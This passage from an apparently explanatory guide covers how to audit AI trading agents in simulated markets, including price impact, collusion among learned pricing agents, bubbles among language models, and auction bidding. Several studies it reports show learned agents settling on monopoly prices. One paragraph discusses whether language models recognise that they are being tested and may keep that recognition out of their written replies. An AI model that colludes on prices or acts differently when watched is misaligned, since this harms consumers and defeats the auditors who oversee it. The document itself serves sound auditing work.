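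EvoMarket instead keeps comparing the simulated order book with the historical one and adds orders to close the gap, which lets it complete a calibrated hour in about 12 seconds. In an audit, this could hide manipulation, because if the tested agent pushes the price away from its historical path, the corrective orders push it back. Zhong and colleagues make the historical target noisier when an experiment injects more orders, but the target remains centred on what happened without those orders.

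After calibration, researchers usually check the simulated market against stylised facts, which are statistical patterns found in most markets. For example, large price moves are more common than a normal distribution implies, and volatile periods cluster together. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) sets acceptance criteria for seven categories of market statistics and checks whether individual investors trade realistically. Passing a check against stylised facts is weak evidence of realism, because very different mechanisms can produce the same patterns. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) reviews two remedies: matching the behaviour of individual traders and orders as well as market totals, and setting the validation targets before calibrating.

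For audits of manipulation, the most important check is how the price responds to the agent's own orders. *LOB-Bench* (2025) measures the response to single events, and found that a neural network trained on order messages reproduced most of it. Large orders are harder. In real markets, the price change caused by a large order that a trader executes in pieces roughly follows a square-root law:

price change = σ × Y × (Q/V)^0.5

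Here σ is daily volatility, Q is the size of the order, V is the day's volume, and Y is a constant of about 0.5. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far, and about half of that move has faded after ten times the execution period.

Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, injected orders split into 100 pieces into five neural simulators of five Nasdaq stocks. They found exponents between 0.63 and 1.21 instead of 0.5. At 0.9, an order four times as large moves the price about 3.5 times as far, rather than twice as far. For the chipmaker AMD, the constant Y was four to seventeen times its real-world value, and no simulator showed a credible price recovery afterwards. To confirm that the networks were reacting to the injected orders, the team repeated each run with the same seeds but hid those orders from the network, and the price moved much less. Simulators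 that scored well on general realism did not reliably score well on price impact.

An agent that pushes prices around would look more effective in such a simulator than on an exchange, so a manipulation audit could produce false alarms. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) calls a simulator that responds correctly to orders the "missing prerequisite" for training and evaluating trading agents realistically. Until one exists, auditors should send test orders to any simulator they use and publish the measured response with the audit result.

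### Choosing the other traders

The other traders affect what an agent learns and how it behaves afterwards. Tran and Yu trained the same small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different rivals. In self-play, it learned to charge its cost plus a fixed 0.50, which is close to the competitive price. Against a scripted rival that copied its last price, it learned to charge the monopoly price. Against one that kept undercutting the monopoly price, it learned to match the cuts.

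The results can also reverse when a trained agent faces a new opponent. A larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its price near the monopoly level against the rival that copied it. But when two copies of the trained model played each other, prices fell below the competitive level. The model's policy was to charge a few cents less than its rival's last price. The scripted rival only matched these cuts, one period late, so prices fell slowly during the 16-period training sessions. The two copies undercut each other for 100 periods, so their prices fell further.

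How traders are matched can change prices. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026), four agents that set prices by Q-learning either kept the same rival or changed rivals at random intervals. Keeping the same rival raised profits by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels (95% interval 20% to 35%). An audit that reshuffles opponents could therefore miss high prices that would develop between two firms that always face each other.

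Each type of counterparty is useful for testing something different. Copies of the audited agent show what happens if competing firms deploy the same product. Scripted traders behave in known ways, so they make good positive controls and placebos. They can also create situations that copies never reach. Other learned agents may find weaknesses the auditor didn't think to script. A mixed population is closest to a real market, but makes it harder to tell which trader caused a result. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), a study of bubbles, handles this by first running markets of 20 copies of one language model, then markets of 24 agents split evenly between two models.

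In a mixed market, the auditor should record which agents trade, because a model family's share of orders can differ from its share of the population. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) ran markets with five agents from each of three model families. Adding explanatory text to an announcement of layoffs raised the share of opportunities on which the Mistral agents traded from 14.0% to 74.7%. Their share of the orders placed after the announcement rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although they were a third of the population in both cases.

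### Empirical game-theoretic analysis

When no formula gives the equilibrium, an auditor can estimate one by simulation. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys the method. The auditor lists a few strategies, simulates every combination of them many times, and enters the average profits in a payoff table. The auditor then finds the table's equilibria and looks for a new strategy that earns more against them. If there is one, the auditor adds it to the list and repeats the process.

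The survey's own numbers can illustrate this. Three bidders compete in first-price auctions for three items sold one after another. Each bids a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of its holdings. Suppose the list starts with two strategies, bidding 0.5 or 0.7 of that value. Over 10,000 simulations of each combination, a bidder's average profits are:

| Bidder's fraction | Both rivals at 0.5 | One at 0.5, one at 0.7 | Both rivals at 0.7 |
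|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 29.9 |
| 0.7 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 0.5 earns more in every column, so in equilibrium all three bid 0.5. This is no longer an equilibrium if bidders can also bid 0.3, which earns 36.9 against two rivals at 0.5, slightly more than the 36.8 from bidding 0.5. If all three bid 0.3, each earns 51.5. A bidder that switched to 0.5 would earn 44.2, and one that switched to 0.7 would earn 28.9, so this is an equilibrium. It remains one if 0.4 is also allowed, because a bidder that switched to 0.4 would earn only about 50.5.

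The new equilibrium is secure because switching away from it reduces a trader's profit a lot. The old one fails because of a difference of 0.1 in average profit. If profits varied between simulations with a standard deviation of 30, each average would have a standard error of 0.3, and that difference could easily be noise.

To audit a learned agent, the auditor enters it as one of the strategies. The agent's deviation gain, which Wellman and colleagues call regret, is the best profit in the relevant column minus the agent's own profit. Sampling error aside, the true gain is at least this large, since a strategy missing from the list might earn more. In a popular version of the method, policy-space response oracles, reinforcement learning trains each new strategy against the current equilibrium, so the auditor doesn't have to invent it.

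The number of combinations to test grows quickly as traders and strategies are added. Twenty interchangeable traders with five strategies can form 10,626 combinations. But checking one suspected equilibrium in which all twenty use the same strategy requires testing only five: the equilibrium itself and the four in which one trader switches to a different strategy.

### Seeds, runs and saved states

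A test that compares a market with and without an agent should use the same random draws in both. Tran and Yu set a separate seed for each session, agent and period. If all the draws came from a single sequence, an extra draw by one agent would change every later draw for the other traders.

Sharing draws can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. To detect an effect of size P at three standard errors, Nigmatulin and colleagues use n = 9σ²/P² measurements, where σ is the standard deviation of one measurement. Suppose total profit in a market varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10, and the agent changes it by 1. With independent draws, the difference between a run with the agent and one without it has a variance of 200, so the test needs 1,800 pairs of runs. If shared draws give the two runs a correlation of 0.98, the variance falls to 4 and the test needs only 36 pairs.

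More runs don't help if they all repeat the same conditions. Nigmatulin and colleagues used 1,024 simulations per direction for each stock, spread over 20 trading days. When they used fewer than five days, the confidence intervals were often narrower but contained the full-sample estimate only 40–68% of the time.

While auditing one finished agent takes many market sessions, auditing a training method takes many separately trained agents. Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B nine times against the undercutting rival, and in four of those runs, two copies of the trained agent made price cuts unprofitable for each other. With only nine runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of training runs that produce this behaviour is 14–79%. If a fault appears in one training run out of five, an auditor must train 14 agents to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

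A saved state should include the order book, every trader's holdings and memory, the current weights or tables of any agent that is still learning, and the position of each random-number generator. The auditor can then copy the market, check how far two unaltered copies drift apart, and run a forced deviation test on a copy.

### Whether results carry over to real markets

Regulators are starting to use simulations too. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the central bank's tests will focus on herding that could amplify market sell-offs.

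Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that experiments on AI agents are more credible than experiments on people, because people may behave differently in a laboratory but AI agents "do not know the difference". His evidence comes from Q-learners, and he is right about them, because a Q-learner's table has rows for market conditions but none for being in a test. However, errors in simulated price responses suggest that the real market would give an agent different inputs from the test market. If so, the agent will behave differently there, even if it always responds the same way to the same inputs.

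The argument is weaker for language models, which read a description of their situation and might infer that it is artificial. For example, Tran and Yu's trading prompt gives the asset one of five possible values in every period, unlike a live account. There is little direct evidence from trading. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a language model played a trader in a public historical case. In more than 120,000 replies, it never mentioned the lawsuit, a court, a settlement or any year after 2013. This supports Goldstein, but a model can recognise that it is being tested without recognising the case, and it may not write down what it has recognised.

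Much stronger evidence shows that small changes in the input alter behaviour. When Tran and Yu shortened the prompt of a lone Qwen3-8B trader without changing the information in it, the trader's orders doubled in a market with little noise trading. They also added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained pricing policies. Twelve of the policies, which had typically charged 2.00, then charged 1.34 in at least 90% of periods. Live data feeds contain many such numbers. The choice of model also matters. Arslan and colleagues found that keeping the same rival raised prices among untrained Qwen2.5 models when the rival's price was hidden, but not among Mistral or OLMo models.

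Some results are more robust to changes in the prompt. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), a "strategic" version of the prompt had no significant effect on trading volume or profits. In Tran and Yu's tests, rewording the prompt changed the size of the orders, but under every wording the models failed to scale up their orders enough when noise trading increased. Tran and Yu therefore rely only on comparisons made within a single prompt.

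Auditors of language models should do the same, and repeat each comparison under several wordings. If an agent trades more aggressively under all of them when its rival's orders are visible, that finding may carry over to a real market, though the exact size of its orders probably won't. If the firm has kept the inputs its agent received in live trading, the auditor can feed them to the sandboxed copy and compare its orders with the live ones. Differences larger than the agent's usual variation between runs mean that the copy or its software doesn't match the deployed system.

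## Testing whether the market allocates and prices well

In a test market, an auditor can measure two kinds of efficiency. Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that traders achieve. Price efficiency is how closely prices follow the asset's value. A market can do well on one and badly on the other, so an audit should report both. It should also report liquidity, which is how little the price moves when someone trades.

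### Gains from trade

When a buyer who values a unit at 10 buys it from a seller whose cost is 3, they gain 7 between them. The price determines how they split the 7 but doesn't change the total. Allocative efficiency is

gains from the trades that took place / largest gains that any set of trades could produce

Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers have costs of 3, 6 and 9. Here are four possible outcomes:

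| Trades (buyer's value – seller's cost) | Gains | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 – 3 and 8 – 6 | 9 | 100% |
| 10 – 3 only | 7 | 78% |
| 10 – 6 and 5 – 3 | 6 | 67% |
| 10 – 9, 8 – 6 and 5 – 3 | 5 | 56% |

The third outcome falls 3 short of the maximum because a buyer who values a unit at 5 got one and a buyer who values it at 8 did not. In the last outcome everyone trades and no trade makes a loss, but the gains are the smallest of the four, so high trading volume is not evidence of efficiency.

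The auditor needs the traders' true values and costs, which are easy to get in a test market that assigns them. Bids are a poor substitute because traders can bid untruthfully and still reach an efficient outcome.

Random pairing provides a baseline for judging a score of 67%. A computer picks a pair at random from those that could trade profitably, and repeats this until no such pair is left. On average, this yields gains of 6.83, a score of 76%, so traders who scored 67% would have done worse than the random average. The worst possible sequence of picks scores 56%.

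### Random traders as a baseline

The random traders in Gode and Sunder's 1993 experiment did much better than this, reaching near-full efficiency. They traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can post prices at any time and a trade occurs whenever a bid meets an ask. To rule out losses, each buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value, and each seller asked a random amount above its cost. Buyers with high values tend to trade early under these limits because they can bid high. Aldridge attributes the efficiency to the market's structure.

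That conclusion is too strong. Gode and Sunder described their limit on bids as a budget constraint enforced by the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that an exchange can check whether a buyer has the money to pay, but not what the unit is worth to that buyer. The limit is therefore a property of the trader, a refusal to trade at a loss that economists call individual rationality. When Gode and Sunder removed it, the random traders no longer allocated efficiently. An auditor should count an agent's loss-making trades separately, because an exchange's rules won't prevent them.

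The random traders also priced badly. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for a simple program that learned which offers others were likely to accept. Cliff and Bruten show in *Zero is Not Enough* that the random traders' average price can also differ significantly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric.

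The baseline must also use exactly the same trading protocol as the audited agents, because the protocol can change the results. A replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that the 1993 result depends on a previously unnoticed assumption about the protocol. In the original set-up, traders could keep drawing new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed this feature and found that refusing loss-making trades was no longer enough for efficiency, and that learning improved the allocation sharply. With the feature in place, learning made the allocation slightly worse.

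With that done, an auditor can report how much of the remaining room for improvement the agents used:

(agents' efficiency − random traders' efficiency) / (100% − random traders' efficiency)

If random traders score 90% and the agents score 95%, the agents have closed half of the gap between random trading and a perfect score. To isolate one agent's contribution, the auditor can replace only that agent with a random trader and rerun the market with the same random draws.

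An agent can beat random traders without being rational. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman applied empirical game-theoretic analysis (described earlier) to a small set of random strategies. They then used reinforcement learning to find profitable deviations from the resulting equilibria.

### Markets without prices

Some markets match people to jobs or school places without using prices, so an auditor can't add up gains in money. The auditor can instead check whether the match is Pareto efficient, meaning that no one could do better without someone else doing worse. The auditor can also check whether it is stable, meaning that no two participants would both prefer each other to the partners they have.

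*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation with formal matching rules. Five agents on one side, such as job seekers, had to pair up with five on the other, such as companies. All the agents knew each other's preferences. In the negotiated markets, they exchanged messages and made offers for up to 30 rounds. In the markets with formal rules, the job seekers submitted rankings and an algorithm chose the match. The study ran 100 trials in each setting, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

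Under deferred acceptance, job seekers apply down their lists while each company holds on to its best applicant so far. This produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while negotiation between randomly assigned partners did so in at most 60%. When job seekers instead took turns in random order choosing from the companies still available, the match was efficient for their side in at least 99% of trials, compared with at most 46% under negotiation.

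Formal matching rules were not always more efficient than negotiation. When job seekers could choose whom to talk to, GPT-5.2 agents reached efficient matches in 84–93% of trials for one set of preferences. The study ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off, so its results may understate how well current models negotiate. Top trading cycles, a rule that lets participants swap priorities, produced efficient matches in less than 50% of trials in some job-market settings. The rule guarantees efficiency if agents submit their true rankings, but they did not always do so. An auditor should therefore measure the outcome under the actual rules even where theory guarantees efficiency.

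### Pricing error, informativeness and liquidity

Write pₜ for the price in period t, vₜ for the asset's value and T for the number of periods. A common measure of pricing error is

pricing error = √[(1/T) Σ (pₜ − vₜ)²]

Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. If an asset worth 14 trades at 10 and then at 18, its average price equals its value, but the pricing error is 4.

Price informativeness is the share of the uncertainty about an asset's value that disappears when one sees its price:

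informativeness = 1 − Var(v | p) / Var(v)

Here Var(v) is the variance of the value before anyone sees the price, and Var(v | p) is the variance that remains afterwards. In the earlier Kyle market, two competing traders together buy 1.42 units for each unit by which the asset is undervalued. If noise trading has the same variance as the value, informativeness is 1.42² / (1.42² + 1), or 67%. (It would fall to 53% if the two colluded and bought only 1.06.)

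An auditor needs to measure both informativeness and pricing error, because a price that is always twice the value is perfectly informative but has a large pricing error. If the value never changes, as in many bubble experiments, informativeness is undefined and only the pricing error is useful.

The auditor can measure liquidity by adding a test order or changing the supply, then recording how far the price moves. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) temporarily increase the supply of a stock by 1%. Without active traders, the price falls by 1% and liquidity is 0. If traders absorbed the whole increase, the price would not move and liquidity would be 1.

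### Reinforcement learners against a rational benchmark

Gufler and colleagues calibrated a market to ten US stocks using data on investors' holdings from 1982 to 2021. For each stock separately, one, two or five deep reinforcement learners divided their money between that stock and a riskless asset. The benchmark was a set of rational traders who saw the same information but also knew exactly how prices form. The learners couldn't see past trades, which rules out collusion as an explanation for the results.

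The study measures price efficiency as the share of variation in price changes that cannot be predicted from public information. The table gives the predictable share, so lower values mean more efficient prices. In the case shown, five traders together had wealth equal to 10% of the stock's market value.

| | No active traders | Five learners | Five rational traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable share of price variation | 13.3% | about 7.6% | about 4.5% |
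| Share of supply shock absorbed | 0% | −0.5% | 15.1% |
| Average return per period | – | about −1.8% | 1.2% |

The learners made prices more efficient while losing money, so an auditor would have learned little about their effect on the market from their returns. They also failed to provide liquidity. The rational traders knew that the extra supply was temporary and bought when the price fell, while the learners treated the fall as a drop in demand, which would reverse only partly. This comparison puts the learners at a disadvantage, because supply had been constant throughout their training.

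A single learner with only 1% of the market's value came much closer to the benchmark of 4.6% per period, earning about 3.7%, so a test of one small agent would have missed most of the problem.

Gufler and colleagues attribute much of the gap to learners disturbing one another. Each learner experiments during training, which adds noise to the prices the others learn from. In a controlled comparison, a learner trained among four rational traders earned 2.8% more per period than one trained among four experimenting learners, although both then faced the same opponents. But the study's breakdown suggests that this noise is the smaller part of the problem. Even after training against opponents that had stopped experimenting, a learner earned 2.9 percentage points less than the best response would have, and experimentation lowered its earnings by a further 1.0 point.

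The study recommends testing an agent first in a market where prices respond to its orders but its rivals don't change, and only then with other learning agents. This order helps an auditor separate an agent's own weaknesses from those caused by training alongside others.

### Bubbles among language models

In a bubble, an asset's price rises far above its value and usually crashes later. *Dissecting AI Trading* tests for bubbles in a market where each trader starts with 100 in cash and four shares. Each period, a share pays an average dividend of 0.70 and cash earns 5%. After 20 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is therefore always worth 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, and the prompt states this.

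Despite that, some models traded at very different prices. With 20 copies of one model in each market, the pricing error was 10.7 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for GPT-4o Mini, but only 0.2 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.03 for DeepSeek V3. The traders extrapolated recent price changes. A 10% rise in the latest period raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about 4 percentage points. Telling every agent to follow momentum raised the price from about 17 to 22, while telling them to focus on fundamentals lowered it to about 15.

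The study also reports a disposition effect, a tendency to sell winning investments and hold on to losing ones. Agents were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above the average they had paid. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study treats the shares agents started with as bought for 14, their true value. For an agent that had bought no others, a "gain" meant that the price was above the true value, so selling made sense anyway. A cleaner test would copy a saved market and change only the purchase price in the agent's records, so that any change in its orders would be due to that price.

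Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a market in which agents forecast prices instead of placing orders. Six agents forecast the next price for 50 periods and earned more the closer they came. The current price was

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, which is the asset's fundamental value, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, so a shared wrong forecast produces a price close to it. The study defined a bubble as a price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In the original experiment with people, five of the six groups produced a bubble.

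Among 15 language models playing against copies of themselves, four always produced bubbles and a fifth, Qwen3-32B, did so in 40% of runs. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. More capable models didn't consistently price better. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles only with its reasoning switched on, apparently because reasoning helped it extrapolate trends.

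Some of the stronger models may have done better because they remembered the published experiment. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions, and could identify the original experiment when asked. An auditor should change the familiar numbers and descriptions in a published experiment before using it as a test. The model rankings are also out of date by late 2026, and a severe bubble disappeared just from replacing Llama 3.1 with 3.3. An auditor therefore has to rerun these experiments with the model and prompt that the firm uses.

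### Errors shared by copies

When traders make independent mistakes, some value the asset too highly and others too low, and their errors largely cancel. Copies of one model have the same training and often the same prompt, so they tend to err in the same direction. Suppose each of n traders makes an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

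With σ = 10, the standard deviation of the average error is:

| Correlation between traders' errors | 1 trader | 20 traders | 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.5, twenty traders are only about as accurate together as two independent ones, and adding more copies hardly helps.

Saxena and colleagues separate the two kinds of error by splitting the average squared forecast error into a common part, due to the average forecast being wrong, and a dispersion part, due to agents disagreeing. The two parts affect the price differently in their market, where the fundamental value is 60. If all six agents forecast 100, each is off by 40 and the price is 98.1. If three forecast 100 and three forecast 20, each is still off by 40, but the price is exactly 60.

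An auditor looking for shared errors should compare forecasts with the fundamental value as well as the realised price. Saxena and colleagues compare forecasts with the realised price. By that measure, six agents that all forecast 100 are wrong by only 1.9, because their shared forecast moved the price towards 100.

To test for shared errors, the auditor can start without a market:

1. Give each agent the same set of valuation problems separately, so that no agent sees another's answer or a market price.
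2. Subtract the correct value from each answer.
3. Compare the correlation of errors between copies of the audited model with the correlation between different models.

The auditor can then run markets with 20 traders, of which 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 are copies of the audited model and the rest are copies of another model. The information, endowments and random seeds should be the same in every market. The single-model markets are essential for comparison, because replacing half the copies with a better model would reduce errors even if diversity had no effect. Suppose a market of model A prices the asset 8 too high and a market of model B prices it 4 too low. If the errors averaged out, an even mix would price it 2 too high. A result close to 8 would suggest that B's agents are following A's.

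In *Dissecting AI Trading*, several markets split evenly between two models had pricing errors between those of markets using either model alone, but some had errors about as large as the worse model's market. Saxena and colleagues placed one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. The Gemini agent began by forecasting the fundamental value, then learned to predict the others' forecasts and followed the trend. It earned more than the Qwen agents, and bubbles formed and burst faster than in markets with six copies of Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and bubbles formed more slowly.

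Mixed markets also need more runs. Saxena and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times. Only two of the six produced bubbles on their own, yet a bubble formed in 52% of the runs, sometimes after 25 calm periods. Even with 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for that share is roughly 38–66%. An auditor who ran the market once, or stopped it halfway, could easily have concluded it was stable.

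## Testing whether an agent bids truthfully or could gain by bidding otherwise

A market can allocate goods well even when its traders misreport their values, so an audit has to test truthfulness separately from efficiency. In a strategy-proof mechanism, the auditor can score bids without knowing anything about the rivals, but under other rules the score depends on how the rivals bid. Both tests assign the agent a value, so neither can detect a user who misstates their value to their own agent.

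### Why truth is the benchmark in a second-price auction

Suppose a bidder values an item at 30. Its profit from three possible bids is:

| Highest rival bid | Bid 25 | Bid 30 | Bid 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 27 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 33 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 25 misses a profitable purchase when the highest rival bid is 27, and bidding 35 makes a loss when the highest rival bid is 33. Neither bid earns more than a bid of 30 in any row, so the bidder doesn't need to guess which row applies.

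*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) shows that a bidder can find the best bid by comparing only neighbouring bids. Suppose bids are whole numbers and the item stays unsold if the highest bids tie. Raising a bid from b to b + 1 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is b, in which case the bidder wins, pays b and gains its value minus b. If its value is 30, moving from 27 to 28 either gains 3 or changes nothing, while moving from 32 to 33 either loses 2 or changes nothing. A bidder that keeps raising its bid while this helps will stop at its value.

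### Four measures of truthfulness

Here are five bids by one agent, with the highest rival bid in each auction:

| Value | Bid | Deviation | Highest rival bid | Profit | Profit if truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 17 | −3 | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 43 | +3 | 42 | −2 | 0 |
| 48 | 48 | 0 | 30 | 18 | 18 |

The mean signed deviation is zero because the low bid and the high bid cancel. It shows whether an agent tends to bid too low or too high, but an agent with large errors in both directions can also average zero. In the mean absolute deviation, 1.2 here, errors can't cancel. The share of exact bids is 60%. This measure needs a stated tolerance, since a bid of 29.99 on a value of 30 is not a meaningful error. The agent loses 4 of a possible 25 in profit, or 16%.

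The profit an agent loses by bidding untruthfully depends on its rivals and can be small even when its bids are clearly wrong. Suppose an agent with a value of 40 faces two truthful rivals whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 49. Bidding 40 earns 8.9 on average and bidding 35 earns 8.5, only 4% less, because the lower bid changes the result only when the highest rival bid falls between 35 and 40. Bidding 20 would lose half the profit. An auditor should report how far bids deviate from truthful ones as well as the lost profit, since an error that costs little against these rivals may cost far more against others.

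### What language models bid

*Engineering Simplicity* tested four model families in second-price auctions with three bidders, whose values were whole numbers drawn at random from 0 to 49. Each model either submitted a sealed bid or took part in a rising-clock auction. In the clock version the price rises in steps of $0.50, and each bidder chooses at every step whether to stay or leave, without learning when others leave. The last one left wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out, so the two versions have the same rule for who wins and what they pay. The mean signed deviations, in dollars, were:

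| Model | Sealed bid | Rising clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too low on average, whereas people in laboratory experiments tend to bid too high in this auction. Claude's overbids and underbids largely cancelled, so its average bid was nearly truthful even though its mean absolute deviation in sealed auctions was about $2.

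The models' written plans suggest where the errors come from. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o used the same approach under three different price rules, including a third-price rule under which the winner pays the third-highest bid:

| Price rule | Equilibrium bid, three bidders | GPT-4o's average bid | Plans that intend to bid below value |
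|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 67% of value | 82% of value | 66% |
| Second-price | 100% | 88% | 68% |
| Third-price | 200% | 88% | 60% |

GPT-4o therefore bid too high under the first rule and too low under the other two. An auditor can repeat this test on any agent by changing only the price rule. If the bids hardly change, the agent is not adjusting them to the rule, and any good score under one rule is due to chance.

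### Why a rising clock helps

In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter standard than strategy-proofness. A mechanism meets it if, at every point where an agent could depart from the truthful strategy, the worst outcome of staying truthful is at least as good as the best outcome of departing.

The sealed second-price auction fails this standard. For a bidder with a value of 30, the worst result of bidding 30 is to lose and earn nothing, while the best result of bidding 25 is to win at a price of zero and earn 30. Bidding 30 is still the better choice, but the bidder must compare the two bids row by row, as in the first table, to see this.

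The clock auction meets the standard. If a bidder values the item at 30 and the price is 20, leaving earns nothing, and planning to stay until 30 can't earn less than that. Once the price passes 30, staying can't earn more than leaving. The bidder therefore never has to consider what its rivals might do.

Obvious strategy-proofness may not fully explain the better bids. *Engineering Simplicity* cites an experiment with people in which seeing the clock and learning when others dropped out both improved bidding, but making decisions step by step brought no significant further improvement. An auditor can therefore infer little about an agent's sealed bids from its good score in a clock auction.

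### How the wording of the rules changes bids

The study also kept the sealed format and added different text to the prompt. These are mean absolute deviations across the four models, in dollars:

| Added text | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The possible outcomes of a bid, laid out as two paths | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| A statement that the bid decides whether one wins, not what one pays | 3.20 | 1.95 |
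| An instruction to consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| A question about what the other bidders will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| A risk-averse personality | 3.20 | 4.71 |

Explaining why truthful bidding is safe improved the models' bidding, and asking them to think about their rivals made it worse. The worst-case instruction had no detectable effect. The evidence for the two helpful texts is moderate, because their effects were statistically significant as planned comparisons but not after a correction for all twenty texts that the study tried.

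The extra underbidding with the risk-averse personality is a mistake, because a cautious bidder should still bid its value in a second-price auction. A risk-seeking personality made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 above its value on average. Some platforms let customers choose a trading agent's risk setting, so an auditor should test every available setting.

Four stronger models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) bid almost truthfully under the standard description, with a mean absolute deviation of $0.03. Two of them deviated much more under a rewording that told bidders their "price to win" would be the highest bid placed by any other player, and that they would win at this price if they bid more. This wording describes the second-price rule correctly, yet Claude Sonnet 5's mean deviation rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5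 models were unaffected. In 145 of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 had correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, although the auction was second-price. An auditor should therefore include accurate paraphrases of the auction rules among the wordings tested.

### Comparisons with human bidders

Decades of laboratory auctions show which formats people find hard, and an auditor might hope to use them to predict where an agent will fail. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, checked whether five models find the same formats hard. To compare auctions with different benchmarks, they divided the mean absolute deviation from the theoretical bid by the average theoretical bid:

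| Auction | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 24.8% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price | 5.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 54.9% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 53.1% |
| Rising clock, related values | 3.5% | 0.8% | no bids | too few bids |

In the auctions with related values, part of each bidder's value is common to all bidders. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash largely shared the human ordering, doing worse in first-price than in second-price auctions and better with a clock. Of the other two models, GPT-5 mini made almost no errors, and Llama 3 8B's errors ran in the opposite order.

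The errors often differed in direction too. About 92% of people's untruthful bids in second-price auctions were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's were too low. The human figures are approximate, because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from published summary statistics. Auditors can use human experiments to decide which formats to test most thoroughly, but not to predict the size or direction of a new agent's errors.

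GPT-5 mini's near-perfect scores came from private-value auctions, in which each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. When the item had one common value that bidders could only estimate, GPT-5 mini's deviation rose to 30% under the first-price rule and 15% under the second-price rule, in samples of 30 bids each. In common-value auctions, the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, and overpays unless it allows for this, a problem known as the winner's curse. Most traded assets are closer to the common-value case, so an agent that passes a private-value test still needs a common-value one.

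Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Llama models, in which the bidders valued the item at, for example, 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value won every auction with both models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B's was exactly truthful only once and ranged from 75 to 100. An auditor who checked only who won would have rated the models equal. Scout's perfect score still needs a further check, because a model that repeats the number in its prompt would get the same score. Running Scout in first-price auctions would show whether it was doing this, since a bidder that repeats its value there never makes a profit.

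### Deviation gain when shading is optimal

As Pieroth and Sandholm (2024) note in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, most mechanisms in practical use are not strategy-proof. Distance from the truth is then the wrong measure. The auditor instead measures the deviation gain, the most an agent could add to its profit by switching strategy while the others keep theirs:

deviation gain at value v = max over b of U(v, b) − U(v, β(v))

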